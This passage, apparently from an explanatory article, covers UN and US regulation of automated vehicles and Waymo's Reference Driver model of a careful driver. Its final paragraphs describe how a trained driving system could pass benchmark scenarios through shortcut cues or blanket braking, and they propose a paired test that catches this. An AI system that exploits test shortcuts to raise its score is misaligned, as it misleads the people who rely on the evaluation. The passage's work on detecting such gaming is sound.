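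The United States has no comparable federal regulation. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the UN draft to inform the American position, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the text into its own law. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would clarify what NHTSA may require of automated vehicles.

The UN group that wrote the rules plans at least two rounds of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for the group's December 2026 meeting in The Hague includes end-to-end systems, SOTIF and the assessment of the competent and careful driver. Any requirement to examine what a trained model relies on would most likely come from this work.

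### A model of a careful driver

In June 2026, Waymo published the Reference Driver (ReD), one way to define the careful and competent driver precisely (Waymo, 2026). ReD, which Waymo developed with Delft University of Technology, is a computer model of how an attentive person avoids a crash. It is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory in which people act to keep surprise low. As a situation develops, the model updates its estimates of what other road users intend, accumulates surprise when they do something unexpected, and selects braking, swerving or both.

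An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimated mainly when an attentive driver would react. ReD can also anticipate a risk and slow down before there is any conflict. In a case like Santa Monica, a reference driver that anticipates the risk might already be going slower than the car when the conflict begins, and the car would then compare less favorably. As far as we know, Waymo has not published a new figure for that collision.

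ReD runs without human annotation, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios. It also fits Koopman's criterion better than an average does, because it produces a result for each situation. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use only.

A comparison with ReD measures the outcome. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in a test scenario, and ReD hits her at 10 km/h while the car stops in time. The car has done better whether it responded to her movement, to a reliable lean or to the texture of one camera's images, so a shortcut that works in the test scenarios will raise the score. If the scenarios consist only of conflicts, a car that brakes for every lean will also score very well, because the score excludes unnecessary braking, such as for someone waiting for a bus.

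Engineers could use such a benchmark to test the caution-only policy directly by running every scenario twice. In the second run, they would give the pedestrian a neutral, upright posture and leave her path unchanged. The car would have to match the reference driver in both runs. A car that passes only with the original posture is relying on something in that posture to reach the minimum, and engineers could detect this without first identifying the cue.
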